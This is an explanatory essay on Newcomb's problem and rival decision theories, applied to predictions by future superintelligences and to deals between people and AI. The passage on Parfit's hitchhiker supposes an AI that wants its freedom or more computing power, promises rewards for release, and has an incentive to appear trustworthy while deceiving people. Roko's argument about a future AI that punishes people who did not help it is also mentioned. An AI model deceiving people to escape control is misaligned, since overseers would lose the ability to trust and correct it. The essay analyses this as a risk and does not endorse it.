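# Newcomb's problem as a model for dealing with future superintelligences

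## Newcomb's problem and the rival rules for deciding it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. A person must choose between two options after a very reliable predictor has forecast the choice and acted on the forecast. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about the right choice ever since, because two principles that almost everyone uses without trouble elsewhere lead to opposite answers here.

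Some writers on artificial intelligence also use Newcomb's problem to reason about how humans should deal with a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such an AI might forecast what a person will do and act on the forecast before the person acts. In some versions, the AI does not exist yet, and people today must decide how to act towards something that may later work out what they did and why.

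### The two boxes

You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor studied you beforehand and forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would one-box, and left that box empty if it forecast that you would two-box. Nobody can change the contents now. You know all this, and you have excellent evidence that the predictor is usually right, but you do not know what it forecast for you.

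| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's original version differs slightly from the one people now repeat. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both of his boxes were opaque and that he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that you have "enormous confidence" in it. They set the accuracy at 90 percent so they can do calculations. To close a loophole, Nozick also specified that the predictor leaves out the million if it expects you to choose at random, say by flipping a coin.

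In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) lists thirteen points that a proper statement of the problem should cover. Most are routine, but one important requirement is easy to miss. Nothing you know about yourself or the set-up may change how likely you think the forecast is to match your choice. Neal shows how this can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The story is meant as a joke at her expense. Neal replies that she could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty, since philosophy students mostly take both boxes and the oracle knew nothing else about her. The opaque box was effectively transparent to her, and most people on either side of the debate would take the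 extra thousand if both boxes were transparent.

### What the choice tells you

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each act by how good an outcome you should expect, given that you do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) describes this as doing whatever you would be glad to hear that you had done.

To apply the rule you need the predictor's accuracy, R, which is the probability that the prediction is correct, given the choice you actually make. Let R be 0.9 for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The expected winnings are then:

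- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So under EDT you take one box, and it isn't close. How bad would the predictor have to be before the answer changed? Write M for the million and K for the thousand. One-boxing has an expected value of R × M. Two-boxing has an expected value of K + (1 − R) × M, because you get the thousand for certain and the million whenever the predictor got you wrong. One-boxing comes out ahead when

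R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With the usual prizes, EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. If the big prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is 0.55. Nozick thought the puzzle needed a nearly infallible predictor, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks he was wrong about how people would behave, and many later philosophers have argued about the case with a predictor that is 90 percent accurate. The low threshold is a large part of why the problem seems to apply outside science fiction, because if EDT is the right rule, even a mediocre forecaster is good enough to justify taking one box.

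R is not the same as the predictor's track record, however. Suppose 95 people in 100 take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts "both" for everyone. It is right 95 percent of the time, yet the opaque box is always empty and one-boxing gets you nothing. For EDT to recommend one-boxing, the predictor must be able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) gives a threshold that accounts for this. The average of the predictor's accuracy for people who take the thousand and its accuracy for people who decline it must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is K divided by M. A predictor that always forecasts "both" scores 1 for two-boxers and 0 for one-boxers, so its average is 0.5, just short of the threshold.

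### What the choice brings about

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. When you stand in front of the boxes, the million is either there or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. Let p be your probability that it is there. One-boxing is then worth p × M, and two-boxing is worth p × M + K, so two-boxing is worth K more whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy, R, doesn't appear in the comparison, so CDT recommends two-boxing whether the accuracy is 60 percent or 99.99 percent.

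Decision theorists call this a dominance argument because one act does better than the other in every possible state of the world. Yudkowsky, who rejects the conclusion, illustrates the argument by supposing that the opaque box has no back and a friend is standing behind it. She sees either a million dollars or an empty box. Either way, you end up a thousand dollars richer if you take both boxes than if you take only the opaque one.

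Dominance arguments can go badly wrong when the act changes which state you are likely to be in. Schmidtz and Wright use smoking as an example. Suppose you will have more fun if you smoke, whether or not you are going to get cancer. Smoking then dominates, but this is a terrible argument for smoking if smoking causes cancer.

EDT also handles some cases badly. Yudkowsky imagines a study in which 90 percent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 percent of people who don't. A second study then finds a gene that is a common cause of both gum chewing and abscesses. Among carriers, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum therefore protects both groups. But chewing is still evidence that you carry the gene, so a simple application of EDT has you avoid gum even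 though chewing it would help you. Some defenders of EDT reply that you can already feel your craving for gum, so chewing it gives you no further evidence about your genes. However, they generally think the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Everybody agrees that correlation matters when the act produces the result, and most people agree that it doesn't matter in the gum case. They disagree about which of these Newcomb's problem resembles. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010), David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue that there is no real conflict, because the one-boxer and the two-boxer are playing different games. The one-boxer treats the forecast as statistically dependent on the choice, the two-boxer treats it as independent, and the problem's description doesn't specify which is right. Neal objects that a forecast independent of the choice would not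 be a forecast at all, since the predictor would have no skill. His objection looks correct. A two-boxer can accept that the forecast and the choice are correlated and still deny that the choice affects the forecast.

### "Why ain'cha rich?" and "You could have done better"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they go home with a thousand dollars while one-boxers go home with a million. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) takes its title from this taunt.

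Lewis, a two-boxer, answered the objection that one-boxers end up richer by saying that he was never offered a million, because there was no million to take by the time he chose. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already made the general point that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich. Their wealth results from what the predictor chooses to reward and is no evidence that they chose rationally.

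Lewis himself called the result a standoff, though this reply sounds decisive. His moral would be neutral between the theories only if a predictor could reward irrational choices whatever the true theory of rational choice is. Suppose a predictor announces that from now on it will leave the million only for people it predicts will make the choice that EDT condemns. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers will nearly always find a million, which makes one-boxing the choice that EDT endorses. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. Nobody can set such a problem for followers of EDT, because announcing the reward is enough to make the choice rational according to EDT. A one-boxer can therefore go on believing, without contradiction, that when one choice foreseeably makes people rich, it is the rational choice, and a two-boxer can go on denying it.

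In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, two-boxers have a taunt of their own. Chloe, who took both boxes, tells Erica, who took one, that Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the forecast was. Erica agrees but doesn't think it matters. She says she took the better bet because one-boxing had a far higher expected value, and she asks Chloe why she isn't rich.

Each taunt rests on a true comparison. Erica compares people who one-box with people who two-box, and those two groups mostly faced boxes with different contents. Chloe holds the contents of the box fixed and compares what one person gets from each choice. Both women accept all of the facts, so the facts can't settle which comparison should guide a choice.

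One-boxers can also argue that Newcomb's problem is fair. In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, Nate Soares, who writes about decision theory with a view to building AI, concedes that some games are rigged. For example, if every player submits a program that presses a green or blue button, and the organiser pays $10 to everyone whose program presses the opposite button from yours, you can't win however well you reason. But Soares says Newcomb's predictor penalises a choice, whatever the reasoning behind it, and anybody can take one box. A two-boxer will answer that this doesn't help someone whose opaque box is already empty. Even so, Soares's argument weakens the complaint that the predictor treats rational people unfairly.

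All of this assumes you are certain that your choice can't influence the contents. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that, and only the opaque box if they couldn't rule influence out. With the usual prizes, even a causal calculation favours one-boxing if you think there is more than one chance in a thousand that your choice determines what is in the box, because that chance of a million is worth more than the thousand you give up. People facing a strange and powerful machine might well have that much doubt about how it works.

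### How people answer

Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box. Benford, who worked with him, recalls in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb saw no reason to fight a God-like being. Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, though he was not satisfied with his own treatment of the problem. He reported that the people he asked split almost evenly, and that nearly all of them found the answer obvious and thought the other half silly.

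In the most recent large survey of academic philosophers, from 2020, 39.0 percent of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2 percent accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8 percent gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists are much less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent one, according to a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author thinks the specialists are badly wrong. The group is small, but its strong preference for two boxes matters to anyone applying the problem to AI, because much of the writing that does so assumes that one-boxing is right.

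AI systems seem to favor one-boxing. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post from early 2026, states its finding in its title (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). It also cites December 2024 research by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, who found that more capable models were more likely to one-box. A system's answer to a famous puzzle is weak evidence of how it would act with something at stake, especially since its training data probably included a good deal of the debate.

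### Choices as the output of a procedure

Many one-boxers who write about AI favour logical decision theories rather than EDT. These theories, which include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT), treat a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also compute or model. Soares explains the idea through the step where he thinks CDT goes wrong. To evaluate one-boxing, a follower of CDT imagines changing today's act while leaving the predictor's forecast unchanged. But the predictor made that forecast by studying the procedure that now produces the act. If the procedure leads to one-boxing, a good predictor will have foreseen it. Soares would therefore have you ask what happens if the procedure has this output wherever anyone runs or models it, in which case you find a million dollars. The gum case is different because a gene that causes abscesses doesn't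 model anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky presents as TDT's main attraction that you take one box and also chew the gum. The main dispute, which critics of FDT press hard, is whether a choice can "settle" the result of a calculation that someone has already finished.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Lewis argued that this is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand. The payoffs are those in the table above, with "the other prisoner leaves the thousand"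 in place of "predictor forecast one box". If you and your partner think alike, your choice is evidence of your partner's, and by the same threshold your partner's choice need only predict yours slightly better than chance.

If the two prisoners are identical copies, in identical rooms, reasoning in the same way from the same information, they will do the same thing, barring some random slip. Either both leave the thousand and get a million each, or both take it and get only a thousand each. EDT and the logical decision theories favour leaving it. Soares says you should trade with a copy of yourself even if you are completely selfish. Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were, since he cannot influence his partner's choice. The case has no practical importance for humans, who have no exact duplicates, but it does for software, which has them.

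### How the predictor became a superintelligence

Nozick wanted a predictor that readers would trust, so he suggested a friendly being from another planet with advanced technology and science. A later teaching page from Weber State University, *Newcomb's Paradox*, invites students to imagine God, a superior intelligence from another planet, or a supercomputer that can probe their brains. Yudkowsky called the predictor "Omega" in an online essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, and opened his 2010 paper with a "superintelligence from another galaxy" that comes to Earth and offers people the boxes. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the paper, and many people interested in advanced AI have encountered the problem in this form.

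The superintelligence, however, is in the story mainly to make the accuracy believable. Lewis had already noticed that nobody needs to make a prediction. A computer could run some process that happens to track your choice and signal a machine to fill the box, and your problem would be the same. He added that the process could run during or after your choice, as long as you can't affect it.

People who think about AI took up the problem mainly because they were worried about an AI in the position of the person choosing, rather than an AI predictor. Soares says he studies decision theory because anyone who wants to build an AI needs to know which ways of making decisions work well. A program is much easier to predict than a person, because others can read its code, copy it, or run it in advance to see what it does. It could therefore routinely meet something like Newcomb's predictor. Soares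 also counts as "Newcomblike" any situation in which another agent knows something about how you decide, even if its knowledge is poor.

Using Newcomb's problem to guide people in their dealings with an AI makes the human the chooser again and the AI the predictor. That may be reasonable, but the original problem makes assumptions that may not all hold between people and a future AI. The human knows that the predictor exists. The predictor has examined the human, and its forecasts distinguish people who will choose differently. It has already acted and cannot reverse what it did. It has also told the human its rule, the human believes it, and it keeps its word even though it gains nothing by paying.

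## Who moves first and who predicts whom

### What makes a situation a Newcomb problem

Philosophers who argue about Newcomb's problem don't always have the same problem in mind. The conditions that matter most for applying it to AI are all on Neal's list:

1. The predictor makes its forecast and acts on it before the chooser deliberates, and nothing she does afterwards can change what it did.
2. It acts by a rule, such as filling the box only if it expects her to take one box.
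3. It is right with the same probability, R, whichever choice she makes.
4. She knows the set-up, including the rule and R, but not the forecast.
5. Nothing she knows about herself changes the accuracy she should expect.
6. Only this one episode matters to her, so she has no reason to build a reputation or to influence later forecasts.

In 2018, the philosopher James Joyce published a shorter list of conditions that overlaps with this one. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, quotes Joyce's first condition, that each possible act has its own type of brain state, and you are certain you will do the act if and only if you were in that state earlier. Joyce then requires the forecast to correlate with the brain state. Neal thinks this is too narrow, since a predictor might work from someone's age or school grades. The difference matters for AI because a machine that forecast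 people's acts from their emails, without scanning anyone, could meet Neal's conditions but not Joyce's.

Neal also insists that the chooser has plenty of time to think after the predictor has acted, because her earlier thoughts could influence the forecast through ordinary causation. He dismisses as ridiculous a proposal to base the predictor on brain signals that come 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. Such a device detects a decision already under way. An AI that watched someone closely and moved a fraction of a second before she did would have the same defect, however accurate it was.

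The condition about self-knowledge is probably the hardest to meet. The philosophy student who could work out that her box was empty clearly failed it. Neal tries to repair her story by supposing that she has only just begun the degree, used to be a military intelligence officer, and has no idea what other philosophy students choose. She then can't deduce what is in the box. But she may well think that an ex-officer is unlike other philosophy students, in which case the oracle's 99 percent record with them is little evidence about her own case. Higher accuracy makes the condition easier to meet, because it is much harder to believe you are an exception when a predictor is wrong about one person in ten thousand than when it is wrong about one in ten.

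Choosing at random can break the same condition. In an example of Neal's, half of the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor always knows which half someone belongs to. It predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, and it is right about 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But someone who knows she has settled on 0.8 also knows that the million is there, so her eventual choice gives her no further evidence about the box. An AI that sorts people accurately by temperament could therefore have an impressive record and still not present a Newcomb problem to anyone who knows her own temperament.

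José Luis Bermúdez doubts that all of this can hold at once in real life. He counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and he thinks that in realistic cases they won't. As Gallow explains the argument, a chooser in a realistic case can, before she decides, gather all the readily available evidence about the predictor's forecast. Her act then gives her no new evidence about the forecast, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Bermúdez challenges anyone who disagrees to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires. He is in a minority. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the book in which Bermúdez makes the argument, Spencer notes that the other contributors argue or assume that such problems are possible.

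Neal responds to the challenge with a predictor that sorts people into categories and forecasts what people in each category have tended to do, which requires only today's technology. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* argues instead that a suitable predictor is hard to find but unnecessary, because a person faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes her choice has been predicted. That is true of her decision, but it leaves open Bermúdez's question of why a rational person would believe her choice had been predicted. The argument also implies that an AI could put someone in a Newcomb problem merely by persuading her that it had forecast her choice, even if it had forecast nothing.

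Bermúdez's argument is strongest when the predictor relies on facts the chooser can check about herself, such as a craving or an occupation. It is weaker against a superintelligence, which might use patterns in her behaviour that she has never noticed and couldn't look up.

### Sensitivity

A predictor can know exactly what you will do and still not act on it. Soares illustrates this with Omicron, the little sister of Yudkowsky's Omega. Omicron puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other. When Omicron tells a logical decision theorist that the contents are already settled and offers either box or both, the theorist takes both.

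Logical decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor would have left the million out if it had foreseen them taking two. Omicron would have put the million in anyway, so they gain nothing by leaving the thousand behind, and they take both boxes. This surprises people who think of one-boxing as a habit of such agents. Likewise, a logical decision theorist who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it will defect, because the rock cooperates with everyone.

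Omicron and the rock both lack sensitivity, which is how much one party's act would differ if the other party's choice, or its policy for choosing, were different. A little arithmetic shows how much sensitivity one-boxing needs. Let s be the chance of finding the million if you one-box, minus the chance of finding it if you two-box. One-boxing is the better choice when

s × M > K

where M is the million and K the thousand, so s must be above 0.001. If the predictor has accuracy R for both choices, the two chances are R and 1 − R, and s is 2R − 1. That gives the familiar threshold of 0.5005 again.

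All the rival theories can use this inequality, but they disagree about how to calculate s. If a predictor is right 90 percent of the time, a follower of EDT compares the probability of the million given each act and gets 0.8. A follower of CDT counts only the difference that the act causes and gets zero. A logical decision theorist asks how the predictor's act would differ if her procedure had a different output, and also gets 0.8. But in the gum case, she gets zero for the part of the correlation that comes from the gene. EDT's figure measures evidence, which may or may not reflect sensitivity.

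But suppose one opponent in ten is a rock, and the other nine cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. A logical decision theorist who doesn't know which kind she will meet has a reason to cooperate with rocks, because the other nine won't cooperate with her if she would exploit one. So how such an agent treats someone who can't respond to it depends on who else it expects to deal with and what those others care about.

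For people facing a superintelligence, then, the accuracy of its predictions settles only half of the question. If the machine has decided how to treat humans for reasons unrelated to their choices, it is an Omicron, and one-boxing would be pointless even if its forecasts were perfect.

### Four relations between people and AIs

Writers who apply Newcomb's problem to advanced AI have at least four relations in mind. The relations differ in who commits first and who has to predict whom, and in each, people have to find out something that the original problem stipulates.

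| Relation | Who moves first | Who predicts | What Newcomb's problem stipulates but must be discovered here |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI predicts a living person | The AI | The AI | How accurate it is about this person, what rule it follows, and whether it has already acted |
| A later AI reads the record of what people did | The people | The people, who must guess its response | Whether the AI will exist, see the record and respond to it |
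| People predict what an AI will do later | The people | The people | Whether they can tell an AI that will keep its word from one that won't |
| Two AIs model each other | Either one, or both at once | Each predicts the other | How well each models the other, and whether it acts on its model |

An AI predicting a living person is the case closest to Newcomb's original problem. Even then, people will often have ordinary causal reasons to one-box. If someone expects to deal with the same AI again, or with another that shares its data, leaving the $1,000 now can make a favorable prediction more likely next time.

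The problem is quite different if people learn of the arrangement before the AI examines them. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine offering a follower of CDT a commitment that binds her to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast. She accepts eagerly, because the commitment will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing. CDT and its rivals therefore give much the same practical advice to anyone who is warned in time and can bind herself. They disagree about what someone should do if she learns of the AI's rule only after the AI has acted.

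Neither party has to move first when two AIs deal with each other. They may be as alike as the two identical prisoners, and they might even read each other's code. Humans are mainly bystanders in such a case, though they have to live with the result.

### A later AI that reads the record

Suppose people today can give up money or effort to help bring about a future AI, and that the AI will look up who helped and treat people accordingly. In the best-known argument of this form, by a forum user called Roko, the AI punishes people who didn't help. A reward is easier to compare with Newcomb's boxes, so say that helping costs you $1,000 and the AI pays each helper $1,000,000.

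You act before this AI does, and it reads a record of what you did, so it has nothing to predict. The analysis in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* implies that this order makes no difference. The analysis has no variable for time, and it stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor directly observes the choice. In this reversed version, according to Wolpert and Benford, the two-boxer has to assume that he can hide his choice completely, so that the predictor can only guess.

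The two-boxer's argument is about causes, and these differ between the two versions even if the table of probabilities looks the same. In the original problem, the money is already in the box or missing from it when you choose. Here, your act causes the record, and the record causes the payment. If you were certain that the AI would respond as described, then under both CDT and EDT you should spend the thousand and collect the million. A two-boxer would help without needing to imagine that he can hide, so the conflict that makes Newcomb's problem interesting no longer arises.

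Nobody is certain. The inequality s × M > K still applies, but s now depends on ordinary doubts about whether any such AI will exist, whether the record will reach it, and whether it will pay people who helped and not people who didn't. If you put these chances at 10 percent, 50 percent and 1 percent, each assuming the earlier ones come true, then s is 0.0005. Helping is then worth $500 to you on average, so keeping the $1,000 is better. You would also have to subtract the chance that some AI pays the people who refused. These estimates are difficult and could be badly wrong, but they raise no dispute between theories of rational choice.

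Whether you face a Newcomb problem depends on whether your act can still change the evidence the AI relies on, not on which of you acts first. Suppose all records of what you did are lost, and the AI infers whether you helped from essays you wrote at school, long before you had to choose. The AI acts decades after you, but you still face a Newcomb problem because nothing you do now can alter its evidence. Lewis allowed for such cases by letting the predicting process run after the choice.

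When the record does survive, the AI faces the Newcomb-like choice. It has already received your help, and paying you would cost it a million dollars without changing how much you helped. An AI that followed CDT would therefore keep the money. One that followed EDT would keep it too, because it has read the record and paying would give it no further evidence about what you did.

Before keeping the money, an AI that followed a logical decision theory would also consider whether people would have helped less if its procedure for handling such cases led it not to pay. Let b be the value to the AI of everyone's help, c the total cost of paying, and s how much more likely people were to help because this is an AI that pays. Then it has a reason to pay if s × b > c. This is the same inequality as before, but the AI is now the chooser and the people of the past are its predictor.

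The people who chose whether to help the AI were probably very poor predictors of its decision. For s to be more than tiny, they would have had to foresee how this particular AI would decide, decades before anyone built it, and to help or refuse accordingly. Someone who helped because of a vague belief that future AIs tend to reward their friends would have helped an AI that pays nothing just as readily, so that person's help did not depend on the AI's decision. In that case, even an AI that follows logical decision theory keeps the money, unless other parties it cares about will punish it for doing so.

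A follower of CDT who gets fair warning can do well by committing itself before the prediction is made. The AI can't do this, because it doesn't exist when people choose. Its builders could commit it by designing it to honour such debts and letting everyone see that they had. An AI might also repay people because it values gratitude, or because it wants today's humans to trust it. In those cases people can best predict what it will do from what they know about its builders, its values and its interests, and Newcomb's problem adds very little.

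### Parfit's hitchhiker, with people as the driver

The problem of whether to pay for something you already have is older than the debate about AI. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver for miles stops, and Parfit promises a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. The driver sees this in his face and leaves him in the desert.

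Parfit says the man in the desert cannot simply decide there that he will pay. The man knows that he never acts against his own interests and that paying will be against his interests when the time comes, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He would have been better off as a trustworthy person.

In Yudkowsky's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, you are stranded in the desert and will die of thirst if a passing driver leaves without you. He wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and he is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying what faces reveal. Real people might pay out of honesty, so Yudkowsky asks what a purely selfish agent would do. A follower of CDT knows that once she is in town, nothing she does can put her back in the desert. A follower of EDT knows that she will already see she is in town, so paying won't be further evidence of it. Neither can honestly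 promise to pay, so both die. A logical decision theorist pays and survives, because she reasons that if her procedure led her to refuse in town, the driver would have seen this in the desert and driven away.

If your life is worth a million dollars to you, this is close to Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Being the sort of person who pays may raise your chance of rescue by a few percentage points even if the driver reads faces only fairly well, and at these prices a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to make it worthwhile.

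Parfit himself would not accept that the survivor's payment is rational just because it was rational to become someone who pays. He argues against that inference with a story. You and he share an island, and you force him to work for you by threatening to blow you both up. He makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, which is sensible because you can see that he has changed and that threatening him is now useless. One day you forget, and threaten to set off the bomb unless he hands over a coconut. He ignores you, and you both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore the threat over the coconut. Defenders of logical decision theories reject that distinction, at least when the other party's earlier act depended on a good forecast of what you would do.

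An AI could also be in the hitchhiker's position. People have something it wants, perhaps more computing power or its freedom, and it offers them something valuable in exchange. They must act first, and afterwards they may have no way to make it keep its promise. As in the case of the later AI and its records, people must predict what the AI will do. The important difference is that this AI already exists, so people can question it, test it and look inside it before they decide, as Ekman can study your face. That gives their choice at least a chance of depending on what the AI will really do.

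The story stipulates that the driver can predict what the hitchhiker will do, but people would have to learn to predict an AI. Ekman also has the advantage of reading another human, who may blush. Parfit, too, has to assume that he can't deceive anyone, since otherwise it might be best for him to appear trustworthy without being so, and then get the lift and keep the money. A capable AI that wanted its freedom would have the same incentive to deceive, and probably more control over how it appears than the hitchhiker has over his face. Soares's case against releasing an AI in return for a promise rests largely on this difficulty.

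Knowing that the AI follows a logical decision theory doesn't help much. A selfish hitchhiker who follows such a theory pays Ekman because he would have left her behind if she weren't going to pay. But she would keep her thousand dollars if the driver stopped for everyone, or relied on a hunch unrelated to whether she would pay.

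## How well a future AI could predict a person's choice

An AI could put a person in Newcomb's position without knowing her well. When the prizes are a million dollars and a thousand, EDT recommends one-boxing at any predictive accuracy above 0.5005. Suppose half the population is tall and half is short, and 50.1 percent of tall people would take one box, compared with 49.9 percent of short people. A predictor that forecasts one box for every tall person and two for every short person would be right about 50.1 percent of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers, which is above the threshold.

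How accurate the predictor must be depends on the prizes, though. If the opaque box could hold only three times as much as the transparent one, the predictor would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for taking only the opaque box to have the higher expected payoff. A real AI might well offer people prizes in a ratio closer to three to one than to a thousand to one. So it matters how close to perfect an AI's predictions could get, as well as whether they could beat a coin toss.

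### Sorting people into categories

Neal's category-based predictor would first choose traits it can observe. In his example, these are whether someone comes from North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 centimetres tall, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Together they make sixteen categories. A trait can help the predictor even if it doesn't influence the choice. Height probably has no effect on anyone's views about decision theory, but shorter people are more often women, and women and men may choose differently.

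The predictor then has to find out what share of each category takes one box. It can't rely on asking people, because they may choose differently when the money is real. Neal proposes that it deceive a sample of people into thinking they face a real predictor with a proven record, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants, and observe what they choose. If the predictor claimed to be 80 percent accurate but the observed choices would allow only 70 percent, it starts again with new people and a lower claim. Eventually it should find an accuracy that it can both claim and achieve, and it can then tell people the truth. Neal says the scheme would require a lot of money and a willingness to bend ethical principles.

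Now it can make forecasts. Here is one of Neal's numerical cases, scaled to 1,000 people in two categories:

| Category | People | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| B | 200 | 110 | 90 |

The obvious rule is to forecast two boxes for everyone in category A and one box for everyone in category B. This correctly predicts the choices of 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73 percent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89 percent). Neal's statement of the problem requires the same accuracy for both groups, so he has the predictor switch its forecast to one box for a random 13.9 percent of category A. It then gets five or six more one-boxers right and about 106 more two-boxers wrong, which brings its accuracy to 77 percent for each group.

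This adjustment reduces the number of people the predictor gets right from 870 to 770. An AI whose only goal was to reward one-boxers would have no reason to make this change. By Lewis's standard, which averages the two accuracies, the unadjusted rule scores 81 percent.

Adding traits should improve the prediction, but the number of categories grows very fast. Twenty yes-or-no traits make more than a million categories, and Neal estimates that the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count the one-boxers in each. If the predictor assumes that traits interact only in pairs, it has just 231 quantities to estimate. That assumption will be somewhat wrong, so Neal suggests using the estimates only to group people by how likely they seem to one-box, and then checking each group against a fresh sample.

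A little evidence suggests that people's choices in Newcomb's problem can be predicted from their answers to other questions. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choices from their answers to several dozen earlier questions. The program didn't exist. Of the 40 people, 65 percent took one box. According to Neal, Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on other people.

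### People who think they are exceptions

A predictor's average accuracy need not apply to someone who knows her own category and how the predictor treats it. The average does apply to someone who has no idea which category she is in. People would probably know their category if it were based on age or birthplace, but they may well not know it if it were based on brain volume or gene variants.

Neal also calculates intermediate cases for a predictor that is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose it uses two categories, and you know that yours contains only a fifth of the population, but you have no idea how people in either category tend to choose. You should estimate its accuracy in your case at about 63 percent, since it could reach 70 percent overall while doing badly with the smaller group. If the two categories are instead equally large, but you know something about yourself that the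 predictor doesn't, and only a fifth of people share that trait, the estimate falls to 56 percent.

An accuracy of 0.56 is poor, but still well above 0.5005. In every example that Neal calculates where the person doesn't know the forecasting rule, her choice remains informative enough for EDT to recommend leaving the thousand. When the prizes are this lopsided, EDT would recommend taking the thousand only if she thought the forecast had almost nothing to do with her, not merely that she was unusual. She might think so if, midway through deliberating, she came up with a seemingly clever new argument for two-boxing and was sure that the predictor's categories couldn't have accounted for it. Neal suggests that the predictor can make such thoughts less convincing by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that many seemingly odd traits are common within them.

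Neal would take both boxes anyway against a predictor whose guesses are only statistically linked to the person's choice. Whether such a link gives anyone a reason to leave money behind is a separate dispute.

### What the predictor knows and you don't

The philosophy student could work out what her predictor would predict because she knew everything it knew. Hoang (2020) generalizes this in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*. He divides a person into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions, and supposes that the belief-forming part is unsure what the decision-making part will do. He points out that large institutions have a similar uncertainty about themselves, and hire outside auditors to learn how they make their own decisions.

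Hoang's predictor has all of the person's data and more, and starts from the same prior beliefs. It estimates the probability that she will one-box and puts the million in the box with that probability, so an estimate of 0.6 gives her a 60 percent chance of finding it there. Let p be her own probability that she will one-box. She expects the predictor's extra data to move its estimate away from p, but she doesn't know in which direction. Let v be the variance of its estimate, which measures how far she expects it to move. If she one-boxes, that is evidence that the estimate was high, and the probability that the million is there becomes p + v/p. If she two-boxes, it becomes p − v/(1 − p). One-boxing has the higher expected value when the difference between these, multiplied by the million, exceeds the thousand:

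v / (p(1 − p)) × M > K

The fraction on the left is the sensitivity, s, as a follower of EDT would calculate it. Hoang has in effect shown what determines s when the predictor knows more than the chooser.

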